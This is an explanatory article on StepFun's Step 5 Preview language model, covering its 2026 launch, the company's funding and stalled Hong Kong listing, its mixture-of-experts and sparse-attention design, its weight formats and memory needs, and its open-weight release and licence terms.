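# Step 5 Preview, StepFun's flagship model of September 2026

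## StepFun and the launch of 20 September 2026

Step 5 Preview is a large language model that the Shanghai company StepFun (阶跃星辰) opened to paying users on 20 September 2026. StepFun presented it as its strongest general model and intended it for agents, software that carries out tasks with many steps. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, and ranked it 25th among 200 models.

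StepFun released the model in stages. On 20 September, customers could send requests to the model but not download it. *阶跃发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (2026), a launch-day report from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, reported that the API (the paid connection for other software) opened fully that day and that the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would follow on 15 October. StepFun released them on that date, according to *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* (2026), a notice in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). The finished version, Step 5, came out on 1 December with the same basic architecture, according to *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026), from the technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

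### What StepFun announced

StepFun's launch announcement, *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), is mostly about value for money. StepFun argued that as agents move from answering questions to finishing tasks, excelling at one skill is no longer enough for an everyday working model, and buyers want a balance of ability, cost, efficiency and range of uses. It said it had designed Step 5 Preview around that balance, mainly for AI coding, software engineering, professional knowledge work and finance. As evidence, it cited the score of 44, which it said put the model among the top three open models in the world, and a cost per task one eighth that of Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic.

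The announcement also described Step 5 Preview as "still" an open-source model, but no one outside StepFun could download it until more than three weeks later. Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary.

Chinese media reported the launch within hours, largely in StepFun's own terms. 凤凰网科技 repeated the score, the one-eighth figure and the results of StepFun's in-house experiments, and ran no test of its own. Such coverage confirms what StepFun claimed and when, but not that the claims are right. The main outside evidence for the claims on launch day was Artificial Analysis' measurement.

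### The terms in the announcement

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. For example, "unbelievable" might be three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Users pay by the token, and Artificial Analysis listed Step 5 Preview at $1.00 per million input tokens (what the user sends) and $2.70 per million output tokens (what the model writes).

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own work so far. Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.7 Flash*, a page on an earlier StepFun model, equates a window of 262,000 tokens with about 393 A4 pages. At that rate, Step 5 Preview's window of 1 million tokens holds roughly 1,500 pages. Filling it once costs $1 at the listed input price.

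Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, so only about 27 billion of them are active for any one token.

StepFun opened one API platform for customers in China and another for customers abroad, plus a website called Studio for people who only wanted to try the model. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. For instance, a code editor can send a faulty file to StepFun's servers and get a corrected one back, and the account holder pays for the tokens.

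A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the user waits and pays for that working because it consists of output tokens. In 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026), a reviewer complained about flagship reasoning models that spend tens of minutes in "thunderous" thinking while the API bill climbs. Step 5 Preview was open to the same complaint. According to Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*, it took an average of 17.3 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index, although that time covers all the work on a task and not just the thinking.

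An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reacting to their results. In StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026), the company described this as a loop of planning, executing, observing and iterating, and called coding its purest form. The launch announcement for Step 5 Preview contains a good example. StepFun asked the model, in ordinary language, to turn an ESP32-S3, a cheap circuit board for hobbyists and product developers, into a keyboard with Bluetooth keys and voice input. The model:

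- read a large amount of documentation on the device and its programming interfaces;
- wrote the code and ran it on the real board through a serial port;
- checked the outcome with a camera, screenshots from the device and simulated mouse movements;
- revised the code whenever the board returned an error, and ran it again.

The demonstration ran for more than three hours. StepFun chose it, so it is better evidence of the kind of work the company has in mind than of how often such work succeeds. It also helps explain the talk of cost, because each turn of the loop adds tokens (documentation, code, error messages, the model's reasoning about them). Over three hours, a small difference in price per token or in wordiness adds up to a large difference in total cost.

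### The company behind it

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, started StepFun in 2023. Its profile on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gives the month as April. China AI Map's *StepFun (阶跃星辰)*, an independent directory entry, describes Jiang as a former chief scientist of Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory that trained many of China's AI researchers. According to the entry, StepFun has more of the laboratory's alumni than any other Chinese AI company, and Yin Qi became its chairman in January 2026. Yin had earlier co-founded Megvii, a company best known for face recognition.

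StepFun wants to earn money from more than API sales. Its stated strategy is "AI plus devices", and it had partners in cars, phones and robotics before the flagship appeared. *阶跃星辰发布旗舰基座模型Step 5 Preview*, a launch notice in the financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), is one of a series of short reports that show how fast the strategy progressed over the summer. On 13 July StepFun announced Step AOS, an operating system for agents, along with a personal agent named Amoo and Step Edge, a family of models small enough to run on devices. It showed a phone, the STEPX Neo, on the same day. Qianli Technology, which develops intelligent systems for cars, said it would bring the operating system, the agent and the small models into vehicles. Yin Qi chairs both companies.

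In one of the more modest ventures, the display maker KTC bought 150 million yuan of StepFun shares and opened talks on improving products such as AI glasses, electronic whiteboards and make-up mirrors. By September StepFun had also taken a stake in a Shanghai chip company that was about three months old.

Step 5 Preview fits into this plan only indirectly, because it is far too large for any phone's memory. Even at one byte per parameter, its 600 billion parameters take up 600 gigabytes. Phones and cars can use a model of this size over a network, while Step Edge handles what has to run locally.

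### Money and the stalled listing

StepFun closed a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and another of almost $2.5 billion in May, for a combined total above 20 billion yuan, according to *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (Phoenix, 凤凰网科技, 2026). China AI Map puts the May round alone at over 30 billion yuan, but its own running total is just over $3.2 billion, or about 22 or 23 billion yuan, so the lower figure is probably right.

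StepFun's revenue was nearly 500 million yuan in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 was about 1.2 billion. In the first five months of 2026, investors gave the company at least forty times its 2025 revenue.

Several of those investors make the hardware that StepFun hopes to get into. Huaqin and Longcheer build phones for other brands, OmniVision makes camera sensors, and ZTE sells phones and network equipment. Tencent, which owns WeChat, also joined the May round, its third investment in StepFun. Another investor in the round was the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, a government fund that had never before invested directly in a developer of general-purpose language models. These details come from *#階躍星辰 新聞*, a running collection of news about StepFun on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

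All this was preparation for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. In April StepFun became a joint-stock company. It also dismantled its offshore structure so that the mainland company could sell shares in Hong Kong directly. In this usual arrangement, a holding company abroad controls a Chinese business through contracts. On 8 June 凤凰网科技 relayed a Wall Street Journal report that StepFun might apply to the exchange that day and that its main investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion. That is roughly 70 times the revenue forecast for 2026. Two other Chinese model developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong earlier in the year, and StepFun would have been the third.

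Reuters reported on 4 December, according to a summary by 鉅亨網, that StepFun and another AI start-up, Infinigence, had suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong after the fall of Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, in an anti-corruption investigation. Regulators were widening a review of technology investments that Chen had supported. Both start-ups have backing from Shanghai's state investors, which *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), identifies as the connection. The news came three days after the release of the final Step 5.

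None of this had happened in September, when StepFun launched its flagship, but the company hoped to sell shares soon. It would have liked investors to see a result such as a place among the top three open models at an eighth of a famous rival's cost. The numbers may be sound, but where StepFun and Artificial Analysis have both measured the same thing, Artificial Analysis's figure deserves more weight.

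### From Step-2 to Step 5 Preview

StepFun's language models got smaller before they got bigger again. Step-2, an early model, had about a trillion parameters, and Step 3 had 321 billion. Step 3.5 Flash, from early 2026, had 196 billion, of which it used 11 billion for each token. It was built for speed. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* page lists a typical output of 100 to 300 tokens per second and a context window of 256,000 tokens. Step 3.7 Flash followed on 29 May and was almost the same size, with an added 1.8-billion-parameter component for reading images.

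StepFun presented its return to a large model as a continuation of its earlier work. In the closing remarks of the launch announcement, it described the two Flash models and Step 5 Preview as one line of work on how to turn computation into ability more efficiently.

StepFun's account of Step 3.7 Flash suggests a more practical reason as well. The company wrote that a model of this scale should not try "to pack every piece of world knowledge into its weights", and gave the model better search tools to make up for the missing knowledge. It also offered an Advisor Mode, in which the small model did most of the work and called on a larger one for the few steps it could not handle well alone, such as planning or recovering from repeated failures. By StepFun's figures, the pair reached 97% of the coding performance of Claude Opus 4.6 at about a ninth of the cost, $0.19 per task against $1.76.

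That is an impressive bargain, but it depends on having a larger model to consult. On its own, Step 3.7 Flash trailed the leading models by a wide margin in the kind of work StepFun was targeting. It scored 49.5 on Toolathlon, a test of coordinating many tools, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.4. On GDPval, which draws its tasks from 44 occupations, it scored 45.8 to Claude's 63.0, and StepFun had calculated its own model's score in-house. Until September, StepFun also had little of its own to offer customers who needed a more capable model. Of the four StepFun models that Artificial Analysis tracks, the three older ones are all Flash versions.

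Step 5 Preview filled that gap at the top of the range and kept the sparse design of the Flash models. It has three times as many parameters as Step 3.7 Flash and nearly four times the context window, but it uses only 27 billion parameters for each token, up from 11 billion.

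## Total and active parameters: how the model is built

Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters, of which 27 billion, or 4.5%, are active for any one token. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token needs. A buyer who considers only the active count will order far too little hardware, and one who considers only the total will expect the model to be much slower and more expensive to run than it is.

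### How a mixture of experts works

Like nearly all large language models, Step 5 Preview is a transformer, a stack of layers that each token passes through in order. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates in two stages. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the entire feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

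StepFun's description of the older Step 3.5 Flash gives concrete numbers. In that model a token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a layer has 288 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The layer works as follows:

1. A small component, the router, computes a score for each of the 288 experts from the token's numbers.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and each produces a new list of 4,096 numbers. The other 280 do nothing.
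3. The layer multiplies each of the eight lists by a weight based on that expert's score, then adds them together, along with the output of the shared expert.
4. It adds this sum to the token's original list and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

If x is the list for one token, the output is

x + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ are their weights. Suppose, to keep things small, that the lists had two numbers each and the router chose two experts, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first expert produced (2, 0) and the second (0, 10), their combined contribution would be (1.4, 3).

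The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry. The router and the experts are trained together, and the resulting split of work between experts is often hard to describe. The router selects experts separately for each token, so neighbouring words may go through quite different parts of the model.

The design lowers quality because the expert that ranked ninth contributes nothing, even if it would have helped. A mixture of experts generally falls between a dense model the size of its active part and a dense model the size of its total in quality.

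### What 27 billion active parameters save

Using a parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. With 27 billion active parameters, Step 5 Preview therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token. A dense model with 600 billion parameters would need 1,200 billion, or 22 times as many.

Step 5 Preview's 600 billion total parameters and 27 billion active parameters both include attention and other components that are not experts. 市象's *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账* (2026), a Chinese business column, is nearly right in describing the 600 billion as the capacity of the whole expert network and the 27 billion as the part used at each step.

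The definition of active parameters can also vary slightly. StepFun counts 11 billion for Step 3.5 Flash, while NVIDIA's documentation lists 13 billion for Step 3.7 Flash, which has the same 45 layers and routing. The newer model's image component has 1.8 billion parameters, which would account for most of the difference.

The estimate of 54 billion operations also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. That work depends on the length of the text, not the number of parameters. It is minor for a short question but becomes the largest part of the computation when the context reaches hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026).

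### Why all 600 billion have to be in memory

The router may send the next token to any expert, so a server has to keep all of them in memory. The memory they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. StepFun lists the exact total on Hugging Face as 604 billion parameters, and it published the weights in three numerical formats.

BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. It covers a very wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP8 uses one byte per number. The version StepFun chose can represent few distinct values, so each block of 128 by 128 weights has its own scale, a number that multiplies those values to fit the weights in that block.

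NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, stores each weight in only four bits. Ignoring the sign, those bits can represent eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 weights shares a scale that multiplies these values. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.026 becomes 0.03, because 3 is the closest value to 2.6. Rounding errors of this size are common at four bits. Small groups limit the errors, because an unusually large weight forces a coarser scale on only 15 others.

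Simple multiplication gives 1,208 GB at 16 bits, 604 GB at 8 bits and 302 GB at 4 bits. The real files are larger at the lower precisions, as 박정환 (Park Junghwan), in *StepFun, Step 5 Preview 가중치 공개* (2026), found by adding up the sizes on Hugging Face for a Korean forum of PyTorch developers:

| Version | Simple estimate | Actual files | Example hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,208 GB | about 1,210 GB | 16 H200 chips or 8 B300 |
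| FP8 | 604 GB | about 650 GB | 8 H200 or 4 B300 |
| NVFP4 | 302 GB | about 394 GB | 4 B300 |

The difference arises because StepFun compressed only part of the model. According to Park, the two smaller versions use the low-precision format for the routed experts in layers 3 to 87. Attention, the routers, the shared experts, the image encoder and the experts in layers 88 to 90 stay in BF16. *Step3p5 NVFP4*, the notes to a 4-bit conversion of an earlier StepFun model, warns against compressing the routers because doing so makes the routing worse and saves hardly any memory.

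A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 GB each, 640 GB in all. The BF16 version is far too large for it. The FP8 files are about 10 GB too big, although the simple estimate leaves 36 GB to spare. The NVFP4 version would fit easily, but it runs only on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and the 80 GB H100 belongs to the previous generation. So none of the three official versions runs on such a server without moving some of the weights elsewhere. Another 4-bit format could solve the problem if someone converted the weights to it.

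A server needs memory for the key-value cache as well as the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for every token in the context, which the model reuses when it processes later tokens. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves about 480 GB for the cache after loading the FP8 version. StepFun warns in its model card that its BF16 hardware examples are only a starting point for loading the weights and do not guarantee enough memory for a request of 1 million tokens, the limit for input and output combined.

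The recipe page of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists Step 3.5 Flash at 235 GB in FP8, a margin of 20% over the simple estimate. The same margin would put Step 5 Preview at about 725 GB. At that size it would not fit on eight 80 GB chips, while Step 3.5 Flash fits on four.

The small number of active parameters also helps when the model is running, though the benefit varies. A server handles many requests together so that each expert loaded from memory can process tokens from several users. NVIDIA measured the NVFP4 version on its GB300 system and reported almost 8,000 tokens per second per chip. According to Park's reading of NVIDIA's chart, each user received only about 14 tokens per second at that setting, and the chip's total fell to about 3,700 when each user received about 100. Comparing speeds therefore requires knowing the per-user speed at which each figure was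 measured.

### One model, two parameter counts

The BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 versions of Step 5 Preview all have the same parameters, although Hugging Face labels the first two "604B" and the NVFP4 version "321B".

The label is a count of stored items. Computers usually store data in whole bytes, so a 4-bit format packs two weights into each one. Hugging Face's counter does not unpack them and counts each of these bytes as one parameter, according to *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* (Brieger, 2026), the description of a compressed version of another model. For the same reason, the site shows about 111 billion parameters for a 4-bit version of Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196.81 billion, according to its description, *Step 3.5 Flash NVFP4*.

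If StepFun had packed every weight of Step 5 Preview, the label would be 302B. The actual label makes it possible to work out how many it packed. Call that number q, in billions. The packed weights count as q/2 and the rest as 604 − q, so

q/2 + (604 − q) = 321

which gives q = 566. About 566 billion weights are in the 4-bit format, and 38 billion are not.

The file size is consistent with this. At half a byte each, 566 billion weights take up 283 GB. A one-byte scale for every 16 of those weights adds 35 GB, and the other 38 billion weights, at two bytes each, add 76 GB. The total is 394 GB, the same size Park found. For the FP8 version, the same split gives 642 GB, within about 1% of the actual size.

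By the same calculation, the routed experts in layers 3 to 87 hold 566 billion of the model's 604 billion parameters, or 94%. The model does not use most of these experts for any given token.

The match between the NVFP4 label and the 321 billion parameters of StepFun's *Step3* is a coincidence.

### Why StepFun built 92 layers

Step 5 Preview has 92 layers, twice as many as Step 3.5 Flash. *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, covers the technical blog that StepFun published with the weights. It compares the model's depth to that of much larger open models such as Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 机器之心's *Kimi K3竟是GPT-2的22580倍，博主「肝」48小时发现* (2026), which makes it more than four times the size of Step 5 Preview. StepFun kept the total parameter count down by making the layers narrow, and calls the design "narrow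 and deep".

StepFun's argument for depth starts with the text an agent accumulates as it calls tools. Writing out a long chain of reasoning about all of it would take a lot of compute, so the model has to make many of the connections while it reads. StepFun calls this implicit reasoning.

Each connection between facts uses up layers. Suppose one document says that a faulty part came from supplier A, another that supplier A's parts all come from factory B, and a third that factory B changed its steel in March. To link the part to the steel, the model has to combine the first two facts before adding the third. Information moves between tokens only through attention, and a token in one layer can draw only on results computed for other tokens in the layers below. If the chain is longer than the remaining layers allow, the model cannot finish it while reading. It would have to write an intermediate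 result as output tokens, which then go back in at the bottom layer.

The layers of a deep network have to run one after another, so adding chips does little to shorten the wait, whereas chips can share the work within a wide layer fairly easily. Deep networks are also harder to train.

The argument is plausible, but StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, has since cast doubt on how much the extra layers achieve. He was speaking about the final Step 5, which has the same basic architecture, in a discussion at Tsinghua University that StepFun published on 7 December and 每日经济新闻 reported. Zhang said there was still no clear causal evidence that greater depth makes a model use fewer tokens, and he credited much of Step 5's efficiency to good data in the last stage of training. He also said that simply adding layers had not really solved multi-step reasoning.

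Step 5 used 53% fewer output tokens per task than Step 5 Preview, which supports Zhang. The basic design did not change, so most of that improvement must have come from training.

Zhang's idea for the next model is to run the same layers repeatedly in a loop, increase the amount of looping during training and check the intermediate results, so that the model learns to use the depth. StepFun knew about looped designs when it built Step 5 Preview but took the more direct approach of stacking more layers.

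### Keeping a deep network stable

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each parameter's adjustment. StepFun trained Step 5 Preview largely in FP8 to save time and money, but some values inside the network grew out of control and the gradients sometimes spiked. At worst, either problem can ruin weeks of work. 智东西 describes three countermeasures.

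StepFun first switched the hidden states, the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer, to FP32, a 32-bit format. Every layer adds to these numbers, and after dozens of layers a few can become very large. Low-precision formats can lose small additions to large numbers. In BF16, for instance, 256 plus 0.5 is still 256, because the format has no value between 256 and 258. After the change, the most extreme values fell almost tenfold. The hidden states take up more memory in FP32, but StepFun found the overhead small.

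The second change concerned normalization, which rescales the lists to keep their entries at a reasonable size. It divides each entry by the typical size of the entries in the list and then multiplies it by a learned factor. StepFun stores the factor minus 1, so a stored 0 means "multiply by 1". In low precision, some of these parameters landed on a critical value and made parts of the network switch on and off repeatedly. The critical value is probably −1, where the factor is zero. The next value that BF16 can represent gives a factor of about 0.004, so a tiny adjustment turns on a channel that was off. Storing these parameters in FP32 lets the factor change gradually, and it takes almost no extra memory because there are so few of them.

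StepFun traced gradient spikes to certain layers in the middle of the network, from which they grew by several orders of magnitude within a few layers. Repeated data seemed to make the spikes worse, but noisy data was not the cause. To control them, StepFun limited only the most extreme 0.00004% of gradient values in each layer, or four in ten million. The usual method scales down the whole gradient when it gets too large, which slows learning everywhere because of a few bad values. StepFun's method made the training curve visibly smoother. Because it changes the true gradient, it could in principle suppress something useful, but it affects very few values.

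StepFun suspects that redundant layers cause the spikes by repeatedly amplifying the same signal. If so, some of the 92 layers largely duplicate their neighbours, which would fit Zhang's later doubts about depth.

### Attention over a million tokens

A full-attention layer compares each token with every earlier one. For a text of 1 million tokens, that makes about 500 billion pairs per layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

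Step 5 Preview avoids most of this in two ways. Three quarters of its 92 layers, or 69, use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. The other 23 can attend further back. The saving is large, but information from before the window can reach the 69 layers only indirectly, through the other 23. StepFun also tested several kinds of linear attention, which compress the past into a running summary. It found little difference in quality and chose the sliding window because it was the simplest.

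Those 23 layers also limit how much text they process. They use a method StepFun calls Sparse GQA, which selects the most promising earlier tokens before doing the full calculation. GQA stands for grouped-query attention, an established way to save memory by letting several attention heads share the same stored data. Attention heads are the units that search the text in parallel.

The model selects tokens in blocks of eight neighbours. It compresses each block's index entries into a single summary, compares the current token with these summaries and picks the best-matching blocks, up to 4,096 tokens in total. It then applies normal attention to the uncompressed data in those blocks. 智东西 likens this to choosing chapters and then reading them closely.

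At the full length of 1 million tokens, the model carefully reads only 4,096 tokens, or 0.4% of the text. To select them, it still has to go through 125,000 block summaries for every new token. That is an eighth of the number it would have to check without blocks, but the number grows with the length of the text. The method saves nothing on a text of 4,000 tokens.

The model may overlook an important detail, such as a single number in an otherwise unimportant block, because the detail may barely affect the block's summary and a layer that does not select the block cannot use it. StepFun found that the selected blocks covered 78.06% of the relevant information, compared with 79.09% for a finer selection that requires more computation. Working in blocks of eight therefore loses about one percentage point. Both methods miss more than a fifth of the relevant information, but the measurement does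 not show how often the missing part would have changed an answer. Other layers and heads may pick up what one of them misses.

DeepSeek had already used a similar approach. StepFun's version was harder to implement with GQA than with the alternatives, which store less data per token and suit this kind of selection better. StepFun still chose GQA because it was more accurate on long texts in the company's experiments and easier to spread over several chips.

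Token merging, which 市象 mentions as another source of speed, solves part of that problem. The model combines the lists of blocks that neighbouring tokens select, but the tokens themselves stay separate, so no text is lost. Neighbouring tokens tend to have related meanings and select many of the same blocks, so processing them together reduces the number of blocks the chip has to fetch. If two tokens each select 512 blocks and have 450 in common, the chip fetches 574 blocks instead of 1,024. It can also do the arithmetic in larger batches, which suits graphics chips much better than many small lookups. However, it does some unnecessary calculation on blocks that only one of the tokens selected. Merging should help most with long inputs, where many neighbouring tokens are available at once, and less when the model is writing its answer token by token.

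Sparse attention reduces computation much more than memory use. A block that looks irrelevant now may matter 10,000 tokens later, so the 23 long-range layers have to keep the data for the entire context. Only the sliding-window layers can discard data for tokens that have left the window.

### What carried over from Step 3.5 Flash

Step 3.5 Flash already had much of this design. BestHub's *How Step 3.5 Flash Bridges the Gap to Top LLMs*, a summary of StepFun's paper on that model, describes the same ratio of three sliding-window layers to each full-attention layer. It also describes gates that can reduce the output of individual attention heads, and Step 5 Preview has gated sliding-window layers too. Both models combine routed experts with shared ones.

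| | Step 3.5 Flash | Step 5 Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 196 billion | 600 billion |
| Active parameters | 11 billion (5.6%) | 27 billion (4.5%) |
| Layers | 45 | 92 |
| Long-range attention | full, in a quarter of layers | sparse, in a quarter of layers |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Step 5 Preview uses about two and a half times as many active parameters as Step 3.5 Flash, mostly because it has twice as many layers. Active parameters per layer rose by only a fifth, from an average of 0.24 billion to 0.29 billion. Total parameters per layer grew faster, from 4.4 billion to 6.5 billion, because StepFun gave each layer a larger pool of experts.

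The main new element is sparse attention, which the longer context window made necessary. At 256,000 tokens, full attention in a quarter of the layers was still practical. At 1 million tokens, those layers would have had to process about 15 times as many token pairs.

While Step 3.5 Flash produces one token, an extra component also guesses the next three. The main model can then check the guesses in a single pass, a technique called speculative decoding, and keep them up to the first mistake. If the first two are right, the user gets them without waiting for two more full passes. Wrong guesses waste some computation but do not affect the quality of the text, because the main model rejects them. StepFun probably kept this feature in Step 5 Preview, since it chose sliding-window attention partly because that works well with speculative decoding. The benefit would be greater than before, because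 each full pass now goes through 92 layers.

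## Proprietary, open weights and open source: what the model was, and when

Step 5 Preview was proprietary for 25 days, until StepFun published the weights and a description of its design on 15 October 2026. Almost everything outsiders know about the model's internals dates from then. The model has had open weights since that date, under a licence that restricts some commercial uses. It has never met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although StepFun called it that from the first day.

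### What each status allows

People can use a proprietary model only through a service that its owner controls or licenses. The owner keeps the weights, and customers send requests and get answers. Some owners also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples, but they decide what it may change and keep the resulting model on their own servers.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for download, even without the training data and code. The term doesn't cover legal rights, so a model can have open weights even if its developer forbids all commercial use of them.

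Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit that has looked after the definition of open-source software since 1998, released a version for AI in October 2024. Under its *Open Source AI Definition*, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it with or without changes. The freedom to modify is worth little without the materials, so the developer also has to provide:

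- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer must describe all of the data, including where it came from and how the developer filtered it, and list whatever other people can download or buy. It does not have to share the data itself, since the law often forbids sharing material such as medical records. Some free-software advocates consider these requirements too lenient.

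| | Proprietary | Open weights | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | through the owner's service | on the user's own hardware, within the licence | on the user's own hardware, for any purpose |
| Modify | only as the service allows | by fine-tuning or editing the weights | also by changing the training itself |
| Inspect | inputs and outputs | also the parameters and the calculations inside the model | also the training code and a full description of the data |
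| Retrain from scratch | no | no | yes, with similar data and enough computing power |

For a model of this size, the last row matters to very few people. Training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as reading it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 27 billion active parameters, training takes about 162 billion operations per token. Training a model of this design from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three months on 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Fine-tuning the finished model on 10 million tokens would take about as much computation as one of those chips does in an hour, although just holding the model would require at least a whole server.

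### The 25 days before the release

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* labelled the model "Proprietary model", while StepFun called it open source and promised the weights for 15 October. Both descriptions were reasonable. Nobody outside the company could download the model yet, but StepFun's promise was credible because the date was less than four weeks away and the company had published the weights of earlier models. It released the weights on 15 October as promised.

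The difference still mattered to customers in the meantime, and "proprietary" was the accurate description for a buyer on 20 September. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, added Step 5 Preview on 8 October and listed StepFun as the only provider, so every request went to StepFun's service. A bank that could not send its documents to an outside company could not use the model, and customers had no other host if the service failed or the price went up.

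OpenRouter's customers put about 18.8 trillion tokens through Step 5 Preview in the seven days to 15 October, the second-highest total on the site, 智东西 reported. Most of that traffic came before anyone could download the weights.

Artificial Analysis later changed the label, and an undated copy of its overview of StepFun's models lists Step 5 Preview as open. The exact date of the change is unclear, but it happened by 26 October, when Park reported the model's place among open-weight models on the site. The obvious reason is the release of the weights. The new label also changed which models Step 5 Preview was ranked against.

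Artificial Analysis's charts also have a narrower category, "Commercial Use Restricted", for models whose licence puts conditions on commercial use. Step 5 Preview fits that definition.

Artificial Analysis lists one of the four StepFun models it tracks, an updated version of Step 3.5 Flash, as proprietary. The final Step 5 was also proprietary at first. Faisal (2026), in *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs*, reported that it was available only through the API and that StepFun had promised the weights without giving a date, a weaker promise than the one in September.

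### What came out on 15 October

According to 爱范儿, StepFun announced 16-bit and 8-bit weights, a technical blog, open-source developer tools and deployment guides. StepFun's Hugging Face collection also contained a 4-bit version, which the announcement did not mention. The 8-bit version is the default. StepFun also put the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face.

The blog also describes how StepFun trained the model to act as an agent, using on the order of a million environments with outcomes that a computer can check. A typical environment might be a faulty program with tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. The model tries the task, and training reinforces whatever led to success.

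StepFun included context compression in this training. On a long job, an agent can fill even a window of 1 million tokens, and it then has to condense the state of the task into a short note and continue from that. If it leaves out something important, such as a fix it has already tried, it may waste an hour trying that fix again. Many agents get a fixed instruction to summarize at this point. StepFun instead trained the summarizing together with the rest of the work, so a summary that later led to failure counted against the model.

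The list of published material does not include the environments, the rest of the training data or the training code. Other developers can learn from StepFun's methods but cannot repeat the training or check the company's account of it.

The first people to download the weights also still needed StepFun's help to run them. The guides explain how to run the model as a service with vLLM or SGLang, a similar program. But as of 23 October, the official releases of both lacked support for Step 5, and users had to run a ready-made software package from StepFun, as Park found. The page for the 4-bit version was a copy of the 8-bit version's page and had no instructions of its own. Problems like these are common in the first weeks after a release and usually go away.

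Few people have a server that can hold the files. About 12 hours after StepFun's last update, Hugging Face showed 287 downloads for the three versions together. That count is very early, but it still contrasts sharply with the trillions of tokens a week on OpenRouter. On the same day, StepFun offered a two-week free trial in Tencent's WorkBuddy, a more practical option for office workers.

Most users benefit from open weights indirectly, if at all. They can choose among competing hosts and read what independent researchers find when they examine the model's internals. The amount of competition will depend on the licence.

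### The licence

StepFun wrote its own licence for the model, the StepFun Model License 1.0. According to Park's summary, most people can use the model without signing anything, but a separate commercial agreement is required for companies that sell access to models as a service and have annual revenue of more than $20 million, and for makers of hardware devices. Neither group needs an agreement for purely internal use. Park's wording leaves it unclear whether the $20 million threshold also applies to device makers.

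Under these terms, a hospital could run the model for its own staff, and a hosting company with $5 million in revenue could sell access to it. A cloud company with $500 million in revenue could let its own engineers use the model but would need StepFun's agreement before offering it to customers.

Under the licence, a model trained to a substantial degree on Step 5 Preview's output is also a derivative. Developers often train a small model on answers from a larger one, a method called distillation. Anyone who distils Step 5 Preview would presumably remain bound by StepFun's terms, even though the new model contains none of Step 5 Preview's weights.

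The exceptions closely match StepFun's business. Large hosts would compete with its API, and device makers are the customers it hopes to win with its "AI plus devices" strategy. Everyone else can help spread the model for free.

StepFun licensed earlier models more permissively. It released both the code and the weights of Step 3 under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep certain notices. NVIDIA's *stepfun-ai / step-3-7-flash* lists the same licence for Step 3.7 Flash, which came out four months before the flagship.

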